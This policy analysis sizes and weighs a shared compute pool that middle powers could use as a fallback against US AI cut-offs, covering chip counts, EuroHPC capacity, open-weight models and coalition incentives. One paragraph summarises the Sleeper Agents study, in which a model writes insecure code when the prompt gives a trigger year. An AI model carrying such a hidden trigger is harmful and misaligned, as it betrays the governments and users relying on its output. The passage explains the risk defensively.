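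Members also need access rules for ordinary times, since idle chips lose value quickly. Research suits such a pool because training jobs regularly save their progress, so they can stop and resume with little loss. Governments could let researchers and start-ups use the pool cheaply as long as they accept interruptions.

Before any crisis, each member would list the public services that depend on AI, how many requests each makes on a busy day and how long it can wait. The members would then merge their lists into one ranking. Ambulance dispatch and hospital triage might come first, benefit payments and customs next, and drafting internal memos last. García-Herrero and Dutta suggest that members measure what share of their critical work has no alternative inside the coalition, and the ranking would provide the data for this.

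The pool must also store models on its own disks, with the software needed to run them. Storage is easy, since a model with 700 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes and fits on a single disk. Testing is expensive, because the pool must check each version for security and for accuracy in every member's languages, then repeat the tests whenever a newer version replaces it.

Routing works best if a ministry's software reaches American models only through a gateway, a program like those some companies already use to choose between models. After a cut-off, engineers can then change the gateway's settings instead of changing hundreds of separate applications. The gateway should also send a small share of real requests to the pool every day, perhaps 2 per cent, so that staff would discover problems before a cut-off, such as the stored model misreading a tax form. The gigafactory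 tender could help, because 40 to 50 per cent of the computing time in the first purchase is for ready-to-use services, including hosted models, suited to public administrations without AI engineers.

The emergency rule determines whose work runs first. Suppose member A paid for 6,000 of a pool's 10,000 chips and member B paid for the other 4,000. After a cut-off, A needs 2,000 chips for its top-ranked services and B needs 5,000. If each member gets the chips it paid for, A has 4,000 left for routine work while B cannot run a fifth of its most urgent services. If the pool runs both members' top-ranked work first, 7,000 chips cover all of it, and the members can divide the other 3,000 by contribution. The second rule does more good, but it rewards a member that pays too little and calls too many services urgent. A limit on each member's top-ranked work, agreed in advance, would reduce that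 incentive.

### How many chips the pool needs

Engineers measure the work of a language model in tokens, which are fragments of words. Suppose the pool serves five million public employees, slightly fewer than France has, and each uses 200,000 tokens a day. Most of these would be input, such as case files, and the rest would be the model's output. The total is a trillion tokens a day, or about 11.6 million a second.

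AI chips usually come in servers of eight. If a server handles 10,000 tokens a second, the pool needs 1,157 servers, or about 9,300 chips, running at full load day and night. Office workers do not send requests at three in the morning, though. If most of the work arrives within about ten hours, the chips are in use for about 40 per cent of the day, and the pool needs about 23,000. In general,

chips = 8 × tokens per day ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second per server × share of the day in use).

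The figure of 10,000 tokens a second is an assumption. The Chinese company DeepSeek published measurements of its live service for one day in February 2025. The service ran the open-weight V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A server wrote about 14,800 tokens a second or read about 73,700. Over the day, the service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using 227 servers on average. Counting both, each server handled about 39,600 tokens a second, four times the assumed rate.

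| Speed of an eight-chip server | Tokens per second | Chips at full load | Chips at 40 per cent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, for a much slower model | 2,000 | 46,300 | 115,700 |
| Assumed | 10,000 | 9,300 | 23,100 |
| DeepSeek, if all tokens were written | 14,800 | 6,300 | 15,600 |
| DeepSeek, with its actual mix | 39,600 | 2,300 | 5,800 |

The last row is optimistic for a government because more than half of the input to DeepSeek's models was text that they had already processed, so the service could reuse earlier results. Without reuse, the same mix would need roughly 9,000 chips at 40 per cent use. Newer models may also be slower. DeepSeek's models used 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters for each token, and a model that uses twice as many per token would need about twice as many chips of the same kind. A range of 6,000 to 23,000 chips seems reasonable for a model of DeepSeek's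 size, and the pool's designers should measure the speed of the model they store.

Demand is harder to predict than speed. An AI agent that works by itself for hours, rereading documents and checking its own output, can use millions of tokens a day. If a tenth of the five million employees had agents that each used five million tokens a day, total daily demand would rise to 3.4 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second and 40 per cent use, the pool would need about 79,000 chips. Governments that automate more of their work will need a larger fallback, and may not notice how fast that need is growing.

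The ranked list keeps the pool to a manageable size. Under the original assumptions, if only a tenth of the work is critical, 23,000 chips could handle the critical work of 50 million employees.

A pool that spans time zones would also need fewer chips per user. When it is five in the afternoon in Brussels, it is eleven in the morning in Ottawa, so Canadian offices could use many of the chips that European offices had stopped using. Members in the same time zone would save few chips this way.

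### Why training needs far more

A pool that only runs existing models pays for inference. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a frontier model is a different kind of expense. Inference costs rise with the number of users, while training a model costs the same however many people later use it. Pooling therefore saves most on training, because ten countries can split the cost of one model. For inference, each new member adds its own demand, so sharing mainly saves on staff, testing and spare capacity.

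Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The chip cluster needed for such a run would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory with 75,000 to 100,000 chips will cost at least €4–5 billion, or roughly €50,000 a chip. At that price, a fallback of 23,000 chips would cost about €1.2 billion, and one of 6,000 would cost about €300 million.

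The same 23,000 chips would make a slow training cluster. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2025, would occupy the whole pool for about 21 months. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish in about five months.

Abecassis and colleagues nonetheless want middle powers to train frontier models together and compete with the leading developers. They argue that countries that only import or adopt models will remain dependent, and that better algorithms could partly make up for having fewer chips. García-Herrero and Dutta's spare wheel needs only enough chips to run a good existing model, so governments could afford it even if joint training failed.

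### What exists in December 2026

Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 "H100-equivalents", the unit EuroHPC JU uses to compare chips of different speeds. The pool in the example is almost the same size, at 23,000. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the AI compute of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The pool would therefore have taken 29 per cent of the other G7 countries' compute but equalled only 2 per cent of the US total.

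EuroHPC JU controls only part of JUPITER. On its earlier supercomputers it manages between 35 and 50 per cent of capacity, according to PRACE, a partnership of European supercomputing centres. The same range would give it 8,400 to 12,000 of JUPITER's chips. Those chips could handle between a third and a half of the trillion-token example at the assumed speed, and all of it at the speed of DeepSeek's service. Europe therefore already has enough hardware for a small fallback.

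But EuroHPC JU allocates that capacity by project, mostly for research. Public authorities and companies are also eligible, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, describes routes ranging from short tests to "extreme scale" projects. Large allocations for AI companies go through a call with a closing date and a panel of experts, according to a presentation from ADR Association (2025), and up to a quarter of EuroHPC JU's computing time is for AI in science.

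These procedures suit science but would be far too slow in a crisis such as the Fable 5 cut-off, which lasted eighteen days. *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call open for European researchers*, from the operators of LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, says that a project may start up to four months after the closing date.

EuroHPC JU's rules allow a faster route. Its governing board can grant "a small percentage" of computing time without a call for proposals, for purposes including emergencies and crisis management, according to slides on the access policy from ENCCS (2021), Sweden's supercomputing competence centre. If that meant 5 per cent of EuroHPC JU's share of JUPITER, it would provide at most 600 chips. The rule could still be the legal starting point for a proper emergency reserve, because it already lets one body release time without a competition.

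Official counts sometimes include machines that don't yet work. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says the organisation has deployed 12 supercomputers, including Alice Recoque in France. In November, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) said Alice Recoque would arrive in 2027. The same release ranks JUPITER fifth in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. That ranking measures scientific calculation, so it is a poor guide to how many government requests a machine could answer.

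EuroHPC JU is also setting up 19 AI Factories, centres attached to its supercomputers that give start-ups and small firms computing time and free advice. Their staff could help a ministry adapt a model. Much of their computing power comes from the same supercomputers, so counting the factories and the supercomputers separately would overstate the total.

The gigafactories would be far larger. In January 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended EuroHPC JU's founding regulation so that it could support them, and the call for bids opened on 30 July. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, describes a €30 billion effort. Three of the seven sites must reach at least 100,000 chips and the other four at least 75,000, although the article gives 100,000 as the minimum for every site. All seven may start with 25,000 or 40,000.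 The minimum for all sites together is 220,000 chips in the first phase and 600,000 in the second.

Most of the money is uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Further EU money depends on the budget that starts in 2028, and private investors are to pay for most of the rest. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* reports that eighteen member states, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, had signed the joint purchasing agreement.

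That deadline has since moved. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets it at 3 December 2026 for the three large sites and 4 February 2027 for the four smaller ones. EuroHPC JU extended the second deadline so that member states could finish their budget procedures. It had planned to select the winners in early 2027. The winners will have up to 18 months after signing to start work, so some sites may not open until late 2028. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027.

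The public money already committed would still buy a substantial fallback. If member states match the €1 billion, governments will have €2 billion to spend over five years, or €400 million a year. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, that pays for about 23,000 chips running continuously, the size of the pool in the example. At €3 it pays for about 15,000. Governments could therefore have a fallback without the second phase, but they would have to reserve the right to take computing time back from researchers and companies in an emergency.

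Canada became EuroHPC's 39th participating state on 30 October 2026, at a summit with the EU in Montréal. EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) says Canada will have access to the organisation's supercomputing, AI and quantum resources. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, confirmed Canada's entry. This is a first step towards the wider consortium that Lagodinsky called for in June. However, the 2021 regulation requires EuroHPC's machines to be located in EU member states. In a crisis, Canada would depend on a host government in Europe to keep its share running, so a written emergency rule matters more to Canada than to Germany.

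India has built its own shared stock of chips. Private companies own them, and the government subsidises researchers and start-ups to rent them. García-Herrero and Dutta put the stock at about 34,000 chips, against a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. Their figure was out of date when they published it, since the Indian government had announced 34,000 in May 2025 and was citing about 38,000 by the end of that year. The scheme serves only users in India, so a coalition would need a further agreement before a hospital in Lisbon or Jakarta could use the chips.

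| Capacity | State in December 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, about 24,000 H100-equivalents | Operating | Research, with some time for companies and public bodies |
| Alice Recoque | Due in 2027 | As for JUPITER |
| 19 AI Factories | Being set up, partly on existing machines | Start-ups, small firms and research |
| Gigafactories, first phase, at least 220,000 | Bidding under way | Mostly commercial, with some time for public users |
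| Gigafactories, second phase, at least 600,000 in total | Dependent on the next EU budget | As for the first phase |
| IndiaAI, about 38,000 chips at the end of 2025 | Operating, with a target of 100,000 | Indian researchers and start-ups |

### Which models the pool would run

A pool could not run closed models such as Claude or GPT without their owners' consent, so it would have to use open-weight models, which have become good. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

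A three-month gap matters little for most office work. A tax office that could do its work with the best model available in September can do it with an equivalent model in December. The gap matters more to users who need the newest abilities, such as the security teams that relied on Mythos 5 in June. An average over many tests can also hide a larger gap in a particular language or profession.

The gap might grow beyond three months. Abecassis and colleagues argue that once open-weight models become powerful enough to help make weapons, security agencies in the leading countries will press developers not to release them. Developers might also stop for commercial reasons. No developer has a legal duty to publish its next model, so a fallback built on open weights also rests on a voluntary practice. But a developer that stops publishing cannot remove copies that others have already downloaded,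 so the pool's model would keep working even if releases ended tomorrow. After a year, it would be about fifteen months behind if closed models kept improving at the same pace.

A licence can restrict how a government uses a model even when the files are on the government's own disks. Abecassis and colleagues mention that the terms of Meta's Llama prohibit most military uses. Before storing a model, a coalition should therefore check whether its licence allows police, border guards and armed forces to use it.

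If the pool runs a Chinese model's weights on its own machines, users' data need not go to China, and the Chinese government cannot switch the model off. But the model could still contain hidden faults. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The paper shows that ordinary retraining may fail to remove such a fault, though it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has planted one.

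The pool can reduce this risk by limiting what a model may do. A model that summarises case files needs no access to the internet and no power to change records, so a hidden fault would have less effect than in an agent that writes software for a hospital. The pool could also keep models from several countries. Once downloaded, Amazon's Ergo would keep working after an American cut-off, just as Kimi would, though it would be about three months further behind. For sensitive jobs, members may reasonably accept the weaker model.

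Abecassis and colleagues conclude that middle powers should develop their own frontier models because open-weight models are "no silver bullets". Their objections are strongest for defence and for economies that want to compete with the leaders over many years. They concede that open-weight models may be adequate for many commercial uses. The best stored model of late 2026 also looks adequate for a fallback that has to keep benefits and hospitals running for weeks or months, provided somebody has tested it on that work.

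### When the chips come from abroad

The gigafactory tender calls for infrastructure that is "immune from extraterritorial interferences", including foreign export restrictions. It also rewards bidders for installing the most advanced chips on the market, which, as Stan points out, will come from America. EuroHPC JU only encourages bidders to consider European chips by the second phase. The 2021 founding regulation aimed to build a supply chain that would limit the risk of disruption, but Europe still has no chip comparable to the American ones.

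Chips that a pool already owns keep working when the seller's government bans further sales. For example, the United States banned sales of H800 chips to China in October 2023, and sixteen months later DeepSeek was using about 1,800 of them to process 776 billion tokens a day. A European pool could probably also keep running after a ban, if nobody could disable its chips remotely. However, DeepSeek had unusually skilled engineers who wrote much of their own low-level software, and a government data centre would need some people like them.

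Without spare parts, the pool would shrink. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would develop a fault each year. If none could be repaired, a pool of 23,000 would lose about 2,100 in the first year and have about 17,300 left after three. This estimate is pessimistic because a restart fixes many faults and the chips in a fallback would carry a lighter load than those in a training run. Buying 10 per cent more chips than needed would probably cover at least the first year. Cooling pumps, power supplies and network switches also fail, and the pool would need spares for those that come from abroad.

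Software would cause trouble more gradually. Installed drivers, the programs that let a computer use its chips, would keep working, but new versions might stop arriving. That would leave security flaws unfixed and could prevent the pool from running models designed for later software. But any program that must contact its maker's server to confirm a subscription could stop at once. Engineers can find these programs beforehand by disconnecting the pool from foreign services for a weekend and seeing what breaks.

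The tender addresses part of this problem, but slowly. Staff of the site's host or its EU-controlled lead company must carry out critical operations inside the EU. Bidders must also plan for European-controlled cloud and AI software, but this software need not be running until four years after a site opens, or late 2032 for a site that opens in late 2028. Until then, a site could depend on American software to assign work to its chips.

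Large cloud companies, including American ones, may also rent part of a gigafactory to run their own services, which need not meet the sovereignty conditions. An American order could stop those services while the public share of the site kept running. For emergency planning, governments should therefore count only the chips that the European operator can run by itself, which may be far fewer than the site's total.

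The gigafactories will be most vulnerable before they open. If an export ban came after a contract was signed but before the chips were delivered, Europe would have a building with no chips. The ban would also stop the second phase, for which operators will have up to twelve months to install the additional chips. JUPITER's chips are already in Germany, so a modest emergency reserve on existing machines would give members some protection during the roughly two years before the first large sites are ready.

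## Whether states would keep a shared pool together, and what they could do instead

Germany or Japan could pay for a small €300 million fallback alone. States therefore need a reason besides price to join a shared pool, and another to stay in it. García-Herrero and Dutta argue for joining on the grounds that, outside the United States and China, the states with strong AI rules produce little AI, while the strongest producer hardly governs it. They leave open what would keep members in the pool.

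### Two scorecards of seven economies

García-Herrero and Dutta rated the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India on two scorecards. One covers eleven layers of production, including minerals, electricity, chip factories, data centres, models and investment. The other covers the seven mechanisms for governing AI, from policy as code to market leverage. They rated each economy as Leader, Strong, Emerging or Minimal on every layer and mechanism.

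The EU leads on five mechanisms but in only one layer of production, chipmaking machines, and that lead is almost entirely due to the Dutch company ASML. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 70 per cent of the world market for making chips to other firms' designs, but Taiwan rates Minimal on all seven mechanisms. India leads in systems that let people decide who may use their data, and South Korean companies lead in the memory chips that AI needs. If each state contributed what it does best, which García-Herrero and Dutta call *coordinated specialisation*, the group would have both rules and hardware.

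The ratings are judgements, because García-Herrero and Dutta thought their evidence (market shares, counts of notable models, statutes and industry reports) too mixed for a numerical index. That is sensible, but it means the ratings can't be added up. A Leader rating in chip-making machines does not make up for a Minimal rating in models if the group wants a working AI service. The group would also still need AI processors designed by American companies, however good its factories were.

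The mismatch does not hold for the United States and China, which rate highly on both scorecards. García-Herrero and Dutta exclude them, arguing that both countries govern AI by owning it or by directing its owners. The distinction is fair, but it leaves only five economies, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between the EU and Taiwan.

In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite view of Europe. They judged that EU members lead in every layer of AI except computing hardware, and put the EU in the same top group as the United States and China. García-Herrero and Dutta rate it Minimal or Emerging in nine of their eleven layers. The ratings differ partly because Tanner and colleagues count governance and skills as layers and credit the EU with what its member states do well, so one country's strength can count for all 27. García-Herrero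 and Dutta compare Europe's three notable models of 2024 with America's 40. Both approaches are defensible, but a government should know whom it was compared with before relying on either rating.

Ratings of this kind help identify who has something to offer, but García-Herrero and Dutta acknowledge that the ratings do not measure whether a coalition would form or last.

### Five states and one pool

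Suppose five states are considering a pool. Each can pay 10, and every payment buys computing power worth 4 to each of the five, including the payer. If all five pay, each receives 5 × 4 = 20 and gains 10. A state that keeps its money while the other four pay gains 4 × 4 = 16. Since paying costs 10 and brings the payer only 4, each state does better by 6 if it doesn't pay, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, none of them pays and they all miss out on the gain of 10.

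Economists call this free-riding. The usual remedy is to exclude those who don't pay, which is easy with computing power because the operator can block an account.

| States that pay | Gain of each payer | Gain of a non-payer who keeps access | Gain of a non-payer who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | – | – |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 0 |

If states that don't pay are excluded from the pool, a state's payoff falls from 10 to 0 when it stops paying, instead of rising to 16. Starting the pool is still awkward, because the first two payers lose money until a third joins. The states can solve this with an agreement that takes effect only once three of them have ratified it.

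The threat of exclusion does not keep a state in the pool once it no longer needs the pool. Suppose one of five members builds its own data centres, which do the same job and are worth 12 to it after costs. It leaves, because it gains only 10 from the pool, and each of the other four then gains only 6. If one of those four has an alternative worth 7, it leaves too, and the last three gain 2 each. The members with the most hardware of their own are the most likely to leave, and their departure would hurt the remaining members most.

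Such a departure gains the leaver 2 but loses the remaining four 16 between them, so they would benefit from persuading it to stay. They could cut its payment from 10 to 7 and cover the difference by each paying 0.75 more. It would then gain 13 by staying, compared with 12 by leaving, and each of the others would gain 9.25 instead of 6. But every member would have a reason to exaggerate what it could gain by leaving. A deposit avoids this problem. If a state forfeits 3 when it leaves, it gains only 9 by leaving, compared with 10 by staying, so it stays without a reduced payment.

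A coalition cannot withhold every benefit from a state that leaves. García-Herrero and Dutta point out that a state with its own computing power could stop sharing it and still profit from the coalition's market leverage. If a supplier makes its product safer in order to sell to four large members, it will probably sell the same product to the fifth. Suppose that 1 of the 4 units from each payment is a benefit that cannot be withheld. A state that leaves still gets 1 unit from each of the other four members' payments, or 4 units in total, without paying anything itself, so it will leave once its own capacity is worth more than 6 units.

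An outside government could also break up the pool by winning over three of its five members. It would have to offer the first slightly more than 10, the second slightly more than 6 and the third slightly more than 2. The last two would then give up without an offer. The offers would total little more than 18, while the pool is worth 50 to its members. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has strong incentives to make such offers to the members of any coalition building its own frontier AI. He imagines it tempting Britain with data-centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls. He also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join in the first place. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) presents a more hopeful view, arguing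 that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help.

There are early signs of American pressure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter to 35 governments, which Reuters reported in August. The draft would bar members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Pax Silica's members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a compute pool. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter.

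### Agreeing rules and publishing measures

García-Herrero and Dutta propose that members agree on rules before building anything and publish shared measures of their progress. They call both steps partial remedies for defection.

Agreeing first makes deposits and exclusion easier to introduce, because a state will more readily accept a penalty for leaving before it knows it wants to leave. But the rules will hold the state with capacity worth 12 only if it would lose something by leaving. Brookings proposes that members receive rights to shared infrastructure and inventions according to what they contribute, and lose subsidised computing if they stop contributing. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate or block them. Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irreversibly. A government that withdrew early would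 lose its initial investment, which would serve as a deposit in Williamson's sense.

The proposed measures are less useful against defection. They include how quickly regulated public services adopt trustworthy AI, and how much critical work has no independent evaluation, no fallback or no alternative within the coalition. These all measure dependence, so they would not show that a member had promised 5,000 chips and delivered 3,000. They might encourage members to leave, since a government whose figures show that all its critical work can run at home has less reason to keep contributing. A register of chips delivered, hours made available to other members and results of joint drills would do more to keep a pool together.

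### The Airbus comparison

García-Herrero and Dutta's main precedent is Airbus, the European aircraft maker. In their account, France built airframes, Britain wings, Germany fuselage sections and Spain tails, under rules agreed in advance and with public funding that lasted for decades. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, also cite European governments' pooling of capital and talent in the 1970s as a precedent.

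Airbus became a popular precedent because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such ventures work. García-Herrero and Dutta admit that it is unrepresentative, and say that joint industrial projects often suffer from weak enforcement and members seeking private advantage. Brookings compares it with a failure, Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud and data infrastructure. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product for which any one party was responsible. Airbus had a company with its own balance sheet that was responsible for delivering aircraft to customers who had placed binding orders. Clear responsibility probably mattered, but the two projects differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

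Airbus also survived a defection. The British government withdrew in 1969, and Britain returned as a full partner only in 1979. Meanwhile, the British firm Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings, partly with German money.

The Airbus partners stayed together partly because their investments had little value elsewhere. A wing designed for an Airbus fits no other aircraft, but a member of a compute pool can take back its share of the chips and rent them to anybody. The Taiwanese and South Korean factories in García-Herrero and Dutta's plan already sell to American companies and don't need a coalition to find buyers. A compute pool would therefore be easier to leave than Airbus was, but also much easier to start, since its members can buy finished chips instead of designing an aeroplane.

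### The member that hosts the machines

A pool may simply move dependence from Washington to whichever member hosts the machines. García-Herrero and Dutta acknowledge this danger and rely on rules agreed in advance to prevent it. Those rules should be enough in ordinary times, but in an emergency the host government could override them because it controls the building, the electricity supply and the police.

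European governments have put their own countries first in an emergency before. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread and Italy asked its EU partners for help, Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment, and France requisitioned masks. Germany lifted its ban after about two weeks. Both countries acted despite EU rules on free trade between members, which were far older and stronger than the rules of any new compute pool would be.

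Members can reduce the temptation to seize shared chips by spreading the machines across countries. If one country hosts all 10,000 chips but may use only 4,000, it can gain 6,000 by shutting the others out. If two countries host 5,000 each and may use 5,000 each, neither gains any chips by seizing its own site. This arrangement does not protect a member that hosts no machines, which would be Canada's position under EuroHPC's present rules. It also raises staff costs and makes large training runs harder, though the training problem matters little for a pool that only runs existing models.

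Spreading the machines also protects them from attack. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is reconsidering the design of its largest AI campus after Iranian attacks on data centres, and may disperse it. The developer, G42, says construction is going to plan. The article adds that American hardware comes with restrictions on whom Gulf operators may serve. A European pool hosted in the Gulf could therefore depend on both its host government and the United States.

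With these precautions, pooling would shift a member's dependence elsewhere but still make it milder. Unlike European users of Fable 5 in June, who had no say in the rules, a pool member would have a vote on them, chips in several countries and some means of retaliating against a host that broke its word.

### Training a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues, whose plan for a joint project was led from Oxford, think middle powers should build a competitive AI model together, not just a fallback. In their view, a state that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on them, while a state that holds back becomes weaker than rivals that use better AI in their industries and armed forces. A fallback would not solve this, because its owners would still rely on foreign models every day. A competitive model would let members use advanced AI widely and control it.

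The plan's supporters believe the talent exists. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes Europeans and Canadians who have settled in California, so it counts researchers the project could approach, whether or not they would move. Abecassis and colleagues expect the project to produce trained staff, good data sets and more capable public bodies even if its model falls short. Yet they argue that only a model that competes with the frontier would reduce both dependence and weakness, and they acknowledge that the project would need American chips.

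Members would have a different reason to defect from such a project. Once they have trained a model and each received a copy, a state could leave the next day and keep its copy. Abecassis and colleagues suggest licensing rights in proportion to contributions, but a licence is hard to enforce against a government that already has the files. Members could deter one another from leaving mainly by withholding access to the next model.

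### Competing fully or bargaining for access

Leicht roughly estimates that a serious frontier project would cost $500 billion over four years. That includes $275–300 billion for about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion for subsidies and payments to keep the support of voters and industries. He warns that his hardware figures may be far off, but on those figures the project would need about 130 times as many chips as a 23,000-chip fallback.

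Leicht calls anything less "sovereignty theatre" and sees little point in a state paying heavily for a second-best model. If the United States withholds the best models and they prove decisive, he argues, a weaker model will not protect its owner, whose engineers won't even be able to see what they should imitate. If the United States doesn't withhold them, importing them is cheaper.

The June cut-off was an intermediate case, because it was temporary. During a temporary cut-off, a tax office needs a model that can do the office's work, even if it is much less capable than Mythos 5. Leicht's argument is persuasive against spending tens of billions on a national company in the hope that it will catch up, but much weaker against spending €300 million on chips that run a downloaded model. Leicht makes a similar allowance in another essay, suggesting that European allies could keep a developer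 such as France's Mistral as a joint fallback.

He doesn't expect any cabinet to approve $500 billion, so in that essay he favours long-term agreements between governments and American developers that combine data-centre projects with guaranteed access to models. He says these agreements must cover three risks. A supplier may raise its prices, so the buyer should be able to switch. Suppliers may ration computing power as oil exporters ration oil, so the buyer should draw on data centres in several countries. A supplier may also cut the buyer off, which no agreement can rule out. For that case he recommends secure data centres for national-security work as well as the joint fallback.

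Chatham House calls a full commitment to one superpower "alignment", and gives the UAE as a successful example. The UAE became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a large American data-centre programme, and used its money and energy to get good terms. But Lutnick's June letter applied to every country, including the UAE. An access agreement may therefore improve a state's terms in normal times without protecting it from an order that makes no exceptions.

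### Buying from one another

Tanner and colleagues recommend *managed interdependence*, in which a government lists what it depends on in each layer of AI, decides which dependencies are dangerous, finds more suppliers for those, and requires systems to work together so that it can switch suppliers. Any state can begin this alone and cheaply. Tanner and colleagues warn that "sovereign" projects can duplicate one another or leave governments with facilities that few people use. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which could lose business to such projects, give money to the two think tanks behind the report. Both say that donations did not influence the findings.

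Brookings also proposes using public purchasing to create demand for alternatives. Governments would reserve a fixed share of their spending in fields such as telecommunications, critical infrastructure and defence, where they care who controls a system. They would also open those contracts to one another's companies, so that a Japanese robotics firm could compete in Europe and a European one in Japan. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing 1 per cent of that would create €20 billion of demand annually. By comparison, the gigafactories are to receive up to €10 billion in public money in total.

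Reciprocal purchasing would make a coalition harder to leave. If access to the other members' contracts is worth 3 to the state with capacity worth 12, staying brings it 13. Companies that win contracts would also lobby their governments to remain. But World Trade Organization rules restrict discrimination against some foreign suppliers, so governments would have to rely on security exceptions. Brookings would start with Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the members would still depend on American hardware.

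### Agency without ownership

In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Belli (2026) judges AI sovereignty by whether a state can still make important choices. He argues that a state should be able to change providers, impose conditions and adapt technology to its needs, even if it owns little of it. He would test any "sovereign" project by whether it gives the state more independent choice, reduces lock-in and avoids new vulnerabilities. A national cloud tied to one foreign provider would fail this test. The approach is attractive for states that cannot afford much hardware. An essay in Lawfare warns that countries without economic advantages risk undermining their own goals when they pursue AI sovereignty.

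Belli recognises that the freedom to switch is worth little without an alternative, and that states find collective action hard to sustain. Ashraf and Veneziano (2026) raise the first problem in a critical review that García-Herrero and Dutta summarise. They object that accounts of strategic agency include too little about how the owners of infrastructure limit a dependent state's choices, and leave out forms of coercion that become visible only during a disruption. For example, a ministry might change suppliers twice without difficulty, then discover when the United States restricts exports that all its possible suppliers are American.

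*Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency* makes a related criticism of political language. It analyses every news article in a large database that used the phrase "sovereign AI" up to April 2025, and concludes that the phrase makes material reliance look like empowerment.

García-Herrero and Dutta offer their pool as an answer to Ashraf and Veneziano's criticism. It is a good answer for an interruption of weeks or months, when installed chips keep running. The criticism still applies over several years, because the members will need new chips and will have to buy them from the same country.

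### What evidence would favour each strategy

The best strategy depends partly on how AI develops, so *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) sets out four scenarios. Some of the evidence that would help governments choose a strategy is already available.

| Strategy or critique | Evidence that would favour it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
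| Shared fallback pool | Members deliver the chips they promised, and hosts run other members' urgent work in drills | EuroHPC members share machines for research but reserve very little for emergencies |
| Joint frontier model | Open-weight models fall a year or more behind, and leading researchers agree to move | The best open-weight model is about three months behind |
| Full competition on Leicht's scale | Long or repeated cut-offs, and treasuries willing to commit hundreds of billions | One cut-off of 18 days; about €1 billion of firm EU money for gigafactories |
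| Bargaining for American access | A partner keeps its access while the United States restricts others | The June order exempted no country, and Britain failed to get an exemption |
| Managed interdependence and reciprocal purchasing | Public bodies switch suppliers quickly in tests, and joint contracts produce systems that buyers keep | Several companies mix models; no binding joint purchasing of this kind |
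| Strategic agency | A state with little hardware changes supplier during a real restriction and keeps its conditions | Users of Fable 5 could switch in June, but the nearest substitute came from the same company |
| Ashraf and Veneziano's critique | One government restricts all the practical alternatives together | In June the US government limited the newest models of two companies, but older ones stayed available |

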